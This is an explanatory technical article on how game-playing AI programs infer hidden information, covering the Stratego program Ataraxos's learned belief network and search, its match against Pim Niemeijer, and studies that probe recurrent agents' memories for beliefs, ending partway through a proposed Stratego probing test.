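In July 2025, a Stratego program called Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the four-time world champion who had beaten DeepNash, and lost only one. Ataraxos uses a belief network, a neural network trained only to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, and searches ahead from its predictions before each move. DeepNash's developers had argued that such explicit modelling of the opponent's pieces would be ineffective early in a game.

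Sokota and colleagues, who built Ataraxos, also ran the same search with a much cruder belief in place of the learned one. The comparison estimates how much a learned belief adds to a program that already plays very well without it.

### A network that names the hidden pieces

Two smaller networks play the game. The set-up network, with 12.6 million parameters (adjustable numbers), fills the 40 starting squares one at a time, taking account of the pieces it has already placed. The move network, with 14.7 million, gives a probability for each legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. Both are transformers trained on 163 million games of self-play, about 3% of DeepNash's total.

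This training does not use the belief network. Sokota and colleagues tried methods that search during self-play, as ReBeL does, but found that the slower games hurt training more than the better moves helped. They trained the belief network afterwards, on games between copies of the finished program. For every position, the network learned to predict one player's hidden pieces from what the other player knew, using correct answers from the simulator.

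With 57.1 million parameters, the belief network is about twice the size of the other two combined. It goes through the hidden pieces row by row, and each prediction depends on the types it has already named. If $x$ is the player's information and the hidden pieces have types $t_1, \dots, t_n$, then

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid x,\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Predicting the hidden pieces one at a time preserves the connections between them, which are lost when each square is estimated separately. For example, once the network has labelled one piece as the Marshal, it can rule out the Marshal for every other piece. The program also never has to list the $10^{33}$ possible set-ups, because drawing one takes at most 40 predictions.

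Training penalises the network by $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the true arrangement. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each arrangement occurs in the training games. The network can therefore approximate the result of Bayes' rule without applying the rule. If Ataraxos chases Colonels more readily with its Marshal than with a Scout, the network can learn from the training games that a chase is evidence for the Marshal over a Scout.

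But the pattern is Ataraxos's own. Experienced players noticed that, more often than people do, the program puts strong pieces near the front, Bombs in the third and fourth rows, and the Flag in a back corner. The belief network will tend to predict the same placements for a human opponent. To help it cope with unfamiliar play, the researchers used dropout, randomly switching off 20% of the network's internal units during training.

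The players also found Ataraxos's pieces harder to identify from their moves than a human's. A network trained on human games could probably infer more from a human opponent's moves.

### Evidence in the inputs

DeepNash's input dropped most evidence about behaviour after 40 moves. The networks in Ataraxos receive the last 32 moves, but also more than 450 grids that describe the board and the game so far. The researchers designed many of these by hand to keep a permanent record of events that experienced players use to identify pieces:

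| Recorded event | What happens | What it may suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A piece moves next to an opposing piece | It outranks that piece |
| Evasion | A threatened piece moves away from the piece that threatened it | It is weaker than that piece |
| Declined attack | A piece passes up an attack it could have made | It is too weak to win, or its owner wants to keep it secret |
| Protection | A piece moves up beside one that is under threat, ready to strike back | It outranks the attacker |

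Suppose Ataraxos's Colonel threatens an enemy Major, and a hidden piece moves next to the Major. The hidden piece may well be the General or the Marshal, or it may be a bluff. The inputs record that the piece protected a Major against a Colonel, and this record remains until the piece leaves the board. Other grids show every piece's starting square and how captured pieces were lost, for example by attacking a piece already known to be stronger.

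The researchers chose which events to record, but the networks have to learn what each event implies, since none of these records assigns a probability to "General" or "Marshal". The move network also receives the records, so it has plenty of evidence about hidden pieces even when the belief network is switched off.

### From sampled pieces to a move

Before each move, Ataraxos follows four steps:

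1. It draws possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network. The number of arrangements is about 1,000 divided by the number of legal moves, so with 25 legal moves it draws 40.
2. It tries every legal move in every sampled arrangement and plays each game forward until the two sides have made 40 moves between them. The move network chooses all of these moves except the first. This gives about 1,000 simulated games, or rollouts.
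3. It averages the move network's value estimates at the ends of the rollouts. The result is an estimated value $\hat q(a)$ for each legal move $a$.
4. It uses these values to adjust the move network's probabilities, and picks a move at random from the adjusted policy.

Forty arrangements out of $10^{33}$ can be enough because the program only needs an average over them. In *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024) measured how quickly such averages converge in Recon Chess, a chess variant with hidden pieces, and found that sampling more than 50 positions improved the estimate only slightly. However, they treated all possible positions as equally likely. If the samples come from a wrong belief, the average converges just as quickly, but to a wrong value.

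The adjustment in step 4 balances three aims:

$$\pi_{\text{search}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big[ \sum_a \pi(a)\,\hat q(a) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_\theta) \Big]$$

The first term is the average value of the moves that the policy would choose. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi') = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi'(a)}$ measures how far one policy is from another and is zero when they are the same. The policy $\rho$ picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random, so the second term discourages Ataraxos from becoming too predictable. The third term keeps the result close to the move network's policy, $\pi_\theta$. The best compromise has an exact formula:

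$$\pi_{\text{search}}(a) \;\propto\; \Big[ e^{\hat q(a)}\, \rho(a)^{\alpha}\, \pi_\theta(a)^{\beta} \Big]^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Ataraxos uses $\alpha = 0.002$ and $\beta = 0.02$. Suppose there are two moves, equally likely under $\rho$, and the move network gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. If the second move's value in the rollouts is 0.01 higher than the first's, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its probability rises from 20% to about 31%. If its value is 0.05 higher, its probability rises to about 73%.

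When Sokota and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, which lets the search ignore the move network's original probabilities, the program played much worse than it did with no search. They explain that the search then exploits peculiarities of the move network, which plays both sides in the rollouts, and that this doesn't work against other opponents.

This search is much simpler than ReBeL's. It improves an existing policy by one step instead of trying to solve the rest of the game, and it needs no public belief state. The researchers acknowledge that a single step limits how much the search can gain, however much computing power it uses.

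### Fifteen wins, four draws and one loss

Niemeijer and Ataraxos played 20 games online over three weeks. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one, a score of 85% if a draw counts as half a win.

If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 would have been about 0.00026. This calculation assumes that the games were independent, but they weren't quite, because Niemeijer could learn from one game to the next. He also knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. According to the Ataraxos archive of the games, Vincent de Boer, who had worked on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for the program. DeepNash's opponents on Gravon had no such advantage, so these games are much stronger evidence than the Gravon results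 of how well a program holds up against someone looking for its weaknesses.

The following month, visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship played 40 games against Ataraxos and won two. Training the program cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash.

Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) summarised a news report on the match and called the belief network Ataraxos's "key advantage". The match is not a test of that claim, because Niemeijer played against only the complete program.

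### How much the learned belief adds

Sokota and colleagues measured the strength of several versions of Ataraxos in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A player rated $d$ points above another should score $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$ per game on average. In one version, they replaced the learned belief with the belief that would be correct if the opponent played uniformly at random. A random player's moves reveal little beyond what the rules imply, so this belief is close to the rule-based table in DeepNash's input.

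| Version | Elo | 95% interval | Expected score against the version without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 | 2091–2100 | 50% |
| Search with the uniform belief | 2148 | 2108–2188 | 58% |
| Search with the learned belief | 2218 | 2177–2266 | 67% |

Searching with the uniform belief gains 53 points, and replacing it with a learned one gains another 70. The program with the learned belief should therefore score about 60% against the one with the uniform belief.

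The intervals for the two searches overlap slightly, between 2177 and 2188, but the difference is probably real. If the two measurements are independent, a 95% interval for the gap runs from about 13 to 132 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of 52% to 68%. The learned belief therefore probably helps, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it helps a little or a lot. The researchers also caution that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego, partly because randomness in players' choices can make differences in strength look smaller.

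A much lighter search, with 200 rollouts of 10 moves each, reached 2169 with the learned belief. This is slightly above the full search with the uniform belief, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The lighter search took about a quarter of the time per move.

Slashdot's description is therefore too strong. The belief network seems to account for a little over half of what the search adds, but the move network already played at a very high level. In Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with fewer pieces, the researchers had to start their matches against people before the belief network was ready, so the move network played alone. It won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, though it beat the top-ranked player, Niemeijer, by only 26 wins to 21, with three draws.

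In a second Barrage series, this time with search, Ataraxos won 31 games against Niemeijer, lost 14 and drew five. Its score rose from 55% to 67%, even though Niemeijer had already played 50 games against the same set-up network. The increase is consistent with search helping, but with 50 games in each series it could also be due to chance.

### What the move network infers by itself

The Elo comparison measures how much the learned belief helps the search. It doesn't measure how much Ataraxos as a whole infers about hidden pieces, because all three versions include the move network. If that network already uses the hand-made records well, a belief network will add less, however accurate it is.

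There is some evidence that the move network learns its own assumptions about the opponent's pieces. Sokota and colleagues report that it learned bad ones when they trained it on games with uniformly random set-ups. In such games the Flag starts in the front row as often as in any other row, so the network learns moves that suit opponents who place it that way. The belief network can't be the source of these assumptions, because it plays no part in the move network's training. But a comparison of playing strength cannot show whether the assumptions are probabilities for particular pieces or only habits, such as attacking too readily in certain places.

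The researchers also tried adding either recurrent layers or temporal attention to give their networks more direct access to the past. Temporal attention lets a transformer look back at earlier positions instead of relying on hand-made records. With the same amount of computation, both additions made the belief network much better at inferring hidden pieces. The hand-made records must therefore leave out evidence about those pieces or present it in a form that is harder to learn from.

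The same changes didn't improve the reinforcement learning when the amount of computing was held equal. Looking back through the game takes more time and memory, so the program plays and learns from fewer games. It also fits poorly with a shortcut that had made training about 2.5 times faster. The shortcut trains the move network only on the moves whose results differed most from those predicted, which make up a quarter or less of all moves. Sokota and colleagues believe that such designs could still produce a stronger player with enough computing.

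Ataraxos used neither addition against Niemeijer. The researchers knew how to build a stronger belief network than the one it used, so the 70-point gain may understate what a learned belief can contribute.

### The same method in two card games

In Hanabi, players work together to play cards in the right order, and each sees everyone's cards except their own. The belief network therefore predicts the player's own hand from the hints and actions of the others. The program's partners are copies of itself, so its assumption about how they behave is nearly correct.

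Sokota and colleagues played 10,000 games in each setting. With two players, searching raised the share of perfect scores from 70% to 78%. With five players, the share rose from 27% when nobody searched to 58% when everyone did, and each additional player who searched improved the result.

Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which two peasants play against a landlord. The belief network predicts which of the other two players holds each unseen card, working from the highest rank to the lowest. The complete program beat its own policy network by an average of 0.107 points per deal, with a standard error of 0.012. The gain was 0.12 for the peasants and about 0.10 for the landlord. This difference is too small to support the researchers' suggestion that the search helps the peasants most because it improves their cooperation.

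Both experiments turn the entire search on or off, so they can't separate the value of the learned belief from the value of looking ahead.

### Two beliefs from the same rules

A smaller study, Morenville and Piette's *Modeling Uncertainty* (2025), compared two ways of tracking hidden pieces and found that a more precise belief made no difference. The constraint-only method records which types each piece could still be, given the rules and the known number of each type. The probabilistic method also estimates how likely each type is under those constraints, using an approximate calculation called belief propagation.

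The methods can differ considerably in full-sized Stratego. A piece that has moved could be any of ten types. The constraint-only method fills in arrangements by choosing at random among the types still allowed, so if the first piece it fills in has moved, that piece has a 1/10 chance of being the Marshal. DeepNash's table counts pieces rather than types, which gives a 1/33 chance.

Morenville and Piette tested the methods in two small games. In Mini-Stratego, each player has five pieces of four types on a 5 × 5 board. In Goofspiel, two players with cards numbered 1 to 13 bid for prizes by choosing a card at the same time. They used two general-purpose programs, each of which draws ten complete arrangements per move and plans as if each were true. One, Pure Monte Carlo, plays out many games from every legal move and averages the results. The other builds a search tree for each arrangement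 and lets the trees vote. Every pair of players met 1,000 times, and the probabilistic versions won these percentages against their constraint-only counterparts:

| Game | Pure Monte Carlo | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-Stratego | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| Goofspiel | 50.1 | 50.9 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so none differs detectably from 50%. The planning method mattered more. With the constraint-only belief, tree search beat Pure Monte Carlo in 55% of Mini-Stratego matches and 79% of Goofspiel matches.

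The probabilities could do little to improve results in these games. In Mini-Stratego, a piece that has moved can only be a Miner or a Soldier, so choosing at random between the two can't be far wrong. In Goofspiel, if players show their bids after each round, as is usual, every remaining card is equally likely to be in any unseen position. The two methods should then produce the same samples, so a difference in results would have been surprising.

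More importantly, both beliefs are policy-independent. Neither changes when a piece runs away from a Miner, whereas Ataraxos's learned belief differs from its uniform one because it uses that kind of evidence. The study's conclusion that tracking what is possible may be enough in many games therefore doesn't conflict with the gain that Sokota and colleagues measured. Morenville and Piette expect probabilities to matter more in games where uncertainty lasts longer, or for programs that use them more directly.

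### A game scored on the belief itself

In most games a belief affects the result only through the moves it leads to, so its quality is hard to judge from the results. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) introduces a game that scores the belief directly. Each player has a hidden king, and there are no captures. On each of their 25 turns, players move one piece and then the king, and assign a probability to each square where the enemy king might be. Their score for the turn is the probability they gave the correct square. All pieces move one square at a time, but rooks and bishops can see along the lines on which they move in chess, and pawns block the opponent's view.

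Murphy compared two beliefs about the hidden king's position. The uniform belief gives every square in the fog the same probability of holding the king, even if the king was visible a turn earlier and can have moved only one step since. The learned belief comes from a small transformer that receives the history of what the player has seen. It was trained on the true king positions from 10,000 games between simple programs.

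In hundreds of matches, programs with the learned belief scored higher on average than matching programs with the uniform one. A similar prediction of which squares the opponent could see helped a program hide its own king, and the best of the hand-designed programs used both. But the uniform belief is a very weak baseline, since even a few deductions from the rules would improve on it. The programs also used their beliefs to choose where to look and to guess, so the scores combine the two benefits.

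The scoring rule also fails to reward honest probabilities. Suppose the king is on one square with a probability of 60% and on another with 40%. A player who reports those figures expects to score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but one who reports 100% for the first square expects 0.60.

Murphy's other measurements address this by comparing how uncertain a belief is with how wrong it is. The uncertainty is the belief's entropy, $-\sum_k q(k)\log q(k)$, where $q(k)$ is the probability on square $k$. The error is the average of $-\log q$ for the square where the king was. If the probabilities are accurate, the two are equal on average. A belief with 90% on one square and 10% on another has an entropy of 0.33. If the king is on the favoured square only half the time, the average error is 1.20, so the belief is badly overconfident.

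The two measures stayed close in most of the matches, which suggests that the learned belief was fairly accurate about the simple programs. They diverged in matches against an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which beat all the others. In the later turns of those games, the learned belief was also poor at predicting whether and where the king would come into view. Murphy suggests that the agent was moving against the belief model's predictions.

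The stronger agent had the chance to learn this because it trained mostly against opponents that used the same belief model to look for its king. The belief model's training games came from programs that moved their kings at random, but the stronger agent chose its king moves deliberately.

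## Reading beliefs out of recurrent memory, 2018–2025

The belief network in Ataraxos outputs probabilities for the opponent's pieces, which researchers can check against the real pieces. AlphaStar's LSTM has no such output. If it contains an estimate of the enemy's army, the estimate is somewhere in a long vector of numbers that nobody designed to be readable. Researchers look for such estimates by training probes on these numbers.

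The clearest results come from small tasks without an opponent, where researchers can compute the correct belief exactly. In these tasks, the memories of trained recurrent networks contain a lot of information about that belief. Results from competitive games are harder to interpret, partly because the correct belief depends on how the opponent plays.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether an agent's memory indicates that the enemy has tanks in the fog. They record many games and save two things at each moment: the memory vector $h$, and the true answer $y$ from the game engine, which is 1 if there are hidden tanks and 0 if not. They then fit a simple model, usually logistic regression:

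$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ but leaves the agent unchanged. Researchers keep the probe simple because a large network might compute the answer itself from whatever the memory contains.

They then test the probe on new games, rather than on random moments held back from the training games. Moments a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so the probe could do well on held-back moments by matching them to near-copies in its training examples.

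Accuracy can also mislead. If the enemy has hidden tanks 5% of the time, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random moment when the fact is true than to a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect probe gives 100%.

### What a successful probe can mean

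A probe may succeed because the fact was already in the network's input. For example, AlphaStar's list of units keeps any enemy building that AlphaStar has seen, so a probe could detect a factory in the LSTM even if the LSTM only passed the list along. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If that probe does just as well, the first probe's success is not evidence that the network inferred anything.

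A probe may predict the hidden fact better from the network's memory than from its current input even if the network never learned to compute that fact. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes recent inputs into its memory, and a probe can often recover them. Researchers can therefore run the same test on an untrained copy of the network and count only the improvement over that copy as evidence of learning.

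A network may also compute a fact and never use it. Researchers can test for this by altering the memory during a game. Replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, for some positive $\alpha$, raises the probe's estimate that there are hidden tanks. If the agent then builds defences against tanks, its play depends on that part of its memory. Because any large change might disrupt the agent's play, researchers compare the result with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

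Probing for beliefs is also difficult because the probe itself can supply the probabilities. Suppose a Kuhn poker agent's memory records only that it holds the Queen and that the opener bet. Researchers train a probe on this memory to predict the opener's card, using games in which the opener follows Kuhn's solution. The probe will learn to give the King a 75% chance, because the opener had the King in three-quarters of the training games where the agent held the Queen and the opener bet. This is the correct belief, but the 75% came from the probe's training data, and the agent's memory need not contain a probability. In a longer game, once the bet is no longer in the current input, a probe on that input would not reveal the problem.

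### Capture the Flag

DeepMind researchers ran an early large probing study on agents that played Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). In Capture the Flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to make them drop the flag. The researchers trained 30 agents together on randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only its own first-person view, as an 84 × 84 pixel image. Its memory included two LSTMs, one updated at every step and the other once every several steps.

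The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question at five time offsets, from 20 frames in the past to 20 in the future. They trained the resulting 200 probes on 4.5 million game situations and tested them on separate games.

One question was whether both flags were stray, meaning that players had dropped them away from their bases. The probe reached an AUC of 91% for the best type of agent and 70% for an agent trained by simpler self-play. A stray flag may be far away behind walls, so the higher result looks like knowledge of something out of view.

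But the game displays the status of the flags on every player's screen, so the image may have contained the answer. The agent did use this display. Jaderberg and colleagues found a single neuron that indicated whether an opponent was holding a flag, and measured which pixels affected it most. The neuron was most sensitive to the flag carrier while that opponent was visible, and to the status display moments later, after the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned.

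Both agents had the same display, so the gap between 91% and 70% reflects a difference in their memories. The better agent kept the flags' status in a form that a simple probe could read more easily. The agents had different memory designs, rewards and training partners, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Neither figure shows that an agent inferred anything the screen had not displayed. A better question would be whether an unseen opponent is in a particular room, because the agent would have to infer the answer.

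Another neuron was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. The researchers counted a neuron as "distinctly selective" if a simple threshold on its activity gave the right answer more than 97% of the time. This standard is easier to meet for rare events. If the teammate held the flag 2% of the time, always answering "no" would be 98% accurate.

The probes also showed how the agent's memory changed over 450,000 training games. They could first read information about the agent's own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about its teammate and tagging. After 45,000 games, many neurons together indicated whether the teammate held the flag, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron did. This is good evidence that training shaped the memory, since the agent received the same kind of input throughout.

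Jaderberg and colleagues never trained the agents to answer the 200 questions, and concluded that the knowledge emerged purely through reinforcement learning. However, that training included two extra tasks, predicting rewards and learning to change parts of the image, which may have led the agents to keep more information in their memory than winning alone required.

People could learn the agents' habits too. Two professional games testers played repeatedly against a pair of agents on one fixed map, drew maps of the routes the agents preferred, and learned to avoid them. After six hours they could win consistently. They had formed a policy-dependent belief about where the agents would be. On maps that changed every game, where this knowledge was less useful, they won only 25% of the time.

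### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Fog again hides the map, except for the areas near a team's own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although this counts 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned.

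OpenAI Five's memory is an LSTM with 4,096 units, which accounts for 84% of the network's roughly 159 million parameters. Five copies of the network control the five heroes, and each copy has its own memory, even though all five receive nearly the same observations.

Berner and colleagues write that strong play requires making inferences from incomplete information and modelling the opponent's behaviour. It is less clear how much of this their training method would teach the LSTM. The method divides each game of about 20,000 steps into windows of 16 steps, or about two seconds, and adjusts what the LSTM stores only according to its effect within the same window.

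The LSTM can still remember for longer than two seconds, because a network that learns to keep information throughout one training window may also keep it through the next. But if an enemy hero disappears into the fog and attacks a minute later, training never directly connects the attack with the decision to store the sighting. OpenAI Five may therefore be better at remembering recent sightings than at tracking an enemy over a long absence. Its wins aren't enough to tell, because precise control and teamwork also win games.

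### Comparing memory with the exact belief

In Quake and Dota 2, researchers know where everything was, but they can't easily calculate what a perfect reasoner would have believed. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, avoided this by using tasks with rules simple enough to compute that belief exactly or approximate it closely.

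In the T-Maze, an agent walks along a corridor of 50 or 100 squares and then turns up or down to find a treasure. Only the first observation shows which way the treasure is, so the agent has to remember it for the whole walk. In a harder version, each step has a 30% chance of going in a random direction, so the agent can't be sure how far it has gone.

In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit but observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In a variant called Varying Mountain Hike, it also doesn't know which way it is facing and has to infer this from how its altitude changes as it moves.

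The researchers trained five types of recurrent network, including the LSTM, to estimate the future reward from each possible action. During training they measured the mutual information between the network's memory $h$ and the correct belief $b$:

$$I(h; b) = \sum_{h,\,b} p(h, b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the memory reduces uncertainty about the belief. It is zero if the memory and the belief are unrelated, and one bit if two beliefs are equally likely and the memory shows which one is correct. Lambrechts and colleagues estimated it with a separate neural network, which gives a lower bound.

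In the 50-square T-Maze, the agent can be in 102 situations before the end: 51 positions for each of the treasure's two possible locations. An optimal agent visits them all equally often, so its memory can contain at most $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and in the 100-square maze they reached about 7.0 out of a possible 7.66.

These figures are high, but most of the bits concern the agent's position. A memory that recorded the position perfectly but not the treasure's location would still hold $\log_2 51 \approx 5.67$ bits, and the agent would turn the wrong way half the time. The total therefore doesn't show whether a network's memory contains the single bit that determines the correct turn.

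Information and reward rose together during training. The table gives their correlation across all five network types. The rank correlation measures only whether networks with more information also tend to get more reward, not how much more.

| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 squares | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, 100 squares | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, 50 squares, random steps | 0.55 | 0.64 |
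| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In both ordinary T-Mazes, no network with less than about 5 bits of information reached the maximum reward. In Varying Mountain Hike, rewards increased sharply as the information rose from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

A correlation like this would appear even if the information did not cause the better results, because nearly everything about a network improves during training. The differences between network types are a little more informative. At the same stage of training, the LSTM had less information than the others in several tasks and also got worse results. But the LSTM may just be harder to train, which would put it behind on both measures. Altering the memory would test more directly whether the information causes the better results.

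### What training makes a network forget

Lambrechts and colleagues then added hidden quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. The agent received noisy observations of them, so a perfect reasoner would also have kept a belief about them. As training went on, the networks' memories contained more information about the useful part of the belief and less about the useless part. Both changes continued long after the agent reached the best possible policy.

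This is better evidence of learning than a high score at the end, because a network that merely stored its inputs would not be expected to drop the useless ones. A single score can also mislead. With four useless quantities in the T-Maze, the memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

A Stratego agent trained in this way might likewise retain little information about a hidden piece that can no longer affect the game. If a probe failed to identify that piece, the agent might still have a good estimate of what the pieces that matter are.

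Lambrechts and colleagues also tested whether the memory still worked when some or all of the agent's actions were replaced with random ones, creating histories that its own policy would rarely produce. The information about the belief still increased during training, although it was lower when more actions were random. The researchers think it still increased probably because the agents had taken some random actions during training and the networks had to estimate the value of every action, not just choose the best one. A network trained mainly to choose actions might do less well, though they expect similar results.

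They also took their findings to suggest that training a network to store more information about the belief would improve its play. A small experiment in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) suggests that such training doesn't always help. The agent had to guess a hidden label from noisy observations, and could take a small penalty to wait for more. Training part of its memory to match the correct belief made it less robust when the observations became noisier than in training. This is weak evidence, because the task was a toy one with only three training runs per method.

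### How much an untrained network already contains

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of why researchers need to probe untrained networks. The study simulated an experiment in which mice smell an odour and usually receive a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version, the drink is omitted on 10% of trials without any signal, so the animal has to infer the omission from the delay.

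Bayes' rule gives the correct belief. Right after the odour, there is a 90% chance that a drink is coming. Suppose half of the drinks would have arrived by now and this one hasn't. The chance that it is still coming is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1} \approx 82\%$$

After 2.8 seconds the chance is zero.

Hennig and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to predict future reward, without ever giving them the correct belief. They then fitted a linear model that predicted the belief, a list of 25 probabilities, from the network's 50 memory units. The table shows how much of the variation in the belief this model explained on new trials, averaged over 12 networks for each version:

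| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Drink on every trial | 38% | 61% |
| No drink on 10% of trials | 41% | 67% |

Training raised the figure from 41%, for a memory with random weights, to 67%. This gain of 26 percentage points is much larger than the differences between individual networks, but it accounts for less than half of the 67%. The 67% alone would therefore overstate the evidence that the network had learned a belief.

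Some of the untrained networks could also support accurate predictions of reward. Among trained networks, the smaller ones predicted reward about as well as the larger ones, though their memories resembled the belief less. A network can therefore perform well without a memory that closely resembles the full belief. Hennig and colleagues found that only trained networks had memories that changed over time the way a belief does.

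### Recovering a whole distribution

An agent that thinks a piece has a 51% chance of being the Marshal should often act differently from one that puts the chance at 99%. *Echo of Bayes*, a 2025 paper, therefore looked for complete probability distributions in the memories of recurrent networks, not just the most likely answer. The researchers trained the networks in two environments where they knew the hidden state and the agent did not. By probing the networks' memories, they reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched the correct ones in both.

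This result supports their hypothesis that learned memories carry out approximate Bayesian inference. But a close match can also arise if the memory keeps a good summary of what happened and the probe turns that summary into probabilities, as in the Kuhn poker example. The memory would then contain enough information to calculate the belief without containing the belief itself.

Zhao (2025), in *Linear Recurrent Memory in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a very simple memory can hold the exact belief in some tasks. The proof covers hidden states that change in a completely predictable way, and it needs only one memory unit for each possible state. The reason is easiest to see for a hidden state $s$ that never changes, such as a poker hand. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns multiplication into addition:

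$$\log b_t(s) = \log b_{t-1}(s) + \log P(\text{evidence} \mid s) + \text{constant}$$

Here $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ after the latest evidence. The constant is the same for every state, so the memory can omit it and keep a running total for each state. Recurrent networks can easily learn to keep running totals.

This shows that such a memory is possible, but ordinary training may not find it. Stratego's hidden pieces never change type, but a memory can't hold a separate total for each of the $10^{33}$ possible set-ups.

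### When the evidence comes from an opponent

In the T-Maze, the rules determine how likely each observation is in each situation, so a network can learn these probabilities once and they stay correct. In a competitive game, the likelihood term in Bayes' rule depends on the opponent's policy.

In the earlier Stratego example, a hidden piece chases a Colonel, as the Marshal always would. If the opponent bluffs this way with a Scout one time in 20, the chase adds $\ln 20 = 3.00$ to the log odds in favour of the Marshal. If the opponent bluffs one time in four, it adds only $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The same move should therefore change the network's memory differently depending on how often the opponent bluffs.

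If an opponent's policy never changed, the network could treat the opponent as part of the environment, and the results from mazes should carry over fairly well. In self-play, the opponent's policy changes throughout training, so the network has to keep relearning what each move implies. After training, it may face a person who plays completely differently.

Researchers therefore have to decide which belief to compare the memory with. When a Kuhn poker agent holds the Queen and sees a bet, the chance that the opponent has the King is 1/2 from the rules alone, 3/4 under Kuhn's solution, and 1 if the opponent never bluffs. An agent trained by self-play to follow Kuhn's solution would probably match only the 3/4.

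The probe must also stay the same when the opponent changes. If researchers retrained it on games against the person who never bluffs, it would assign the King a 100% probability, even though the agent's memory had not changed.

A new opponent can change what an observation means. The random-action test by Lambrechts and colleagues doesn't cover this problem. It changed the agent's actions but not the maze, so each observation still meant the same thing.

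### A proposed test for Stratego

The following proposed test would check whether the memory of a recurrent Stratego agent trained by self-play contains a policy-dependent belief. The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration.

Suppose two of the opponent's hidden pieces have moved, and one is the Marshal and the other a Miner. Under the rules, each has a 1/2 chance of being the Marshal. Researchers could build two histories that contain the same moves in a different order. In one, the agent's Major, whose rank the opponent already knows, moves next to one of the hidden pieces, which then steps back. In the other, the piece steps back first, so the Major arrives too far away to threaten it. In both, the Major then moves away and the same 60 moves follow.

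The final boards are identical, and so are the probabilities that follow from the rules. But a Miner has good reason to retreat from a Major, which would capture it, and the Marshal does not. Suppose the Miner steps back from the threat 80% of the time and the Marshal 10%, and that either steps back 30% of the time when there is no threat. If all the other moves are equally likely with either piece, the chance that the piece is the Marshal is $0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) \approx 11\%$ after it retreats from the threat and 50% after it steps back without one.

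In real games, researchers could calculate these figures from the agent's own policy. For each possible arrangement $x$ of the hidden pieces,

$$P(x \mid \text{history}) \propto \sigma(x) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid x, \text{history up to } t)$$

where $\sigma(x)$ is the probability that the agent would have started with that arrangement, and the product covers every move $a_t$ by the opponent. This is impossible early in the game but manageable near the end. Six hidden pieces of different types have at most 720 arrangements, so for 200 opposing moves the researchers would need at most 144,000 move probabilities.

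They would then train a probe to predict hidden pieces from the agent's memory. They would leave out every game in which a piece retreated from a threat, so the probe could not learn what a retreat implies. If the probe still gave the Marshal a lower probability after the retreat, the memory would probably contain a general estimate of the piece's strength, which the retreat had changed. If the probe could separate the two histories only after training on retreats, the memory might contain only a record of the retreat.

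An untrained copy of the agent might also respond differently to the two histories, because the order of the moves could leave traces in its memory. To rule this out, the researchers could train another agent in games where the Marshal bluffs by retreating as often as the Miner does. The correct beliefs would then be:

| Training games | What the piece did | Chance of the Marshal from the rules | Chance of the Marshal given the policy |
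|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal rarely retreats | Retreated from the Major | 50% | 11% |
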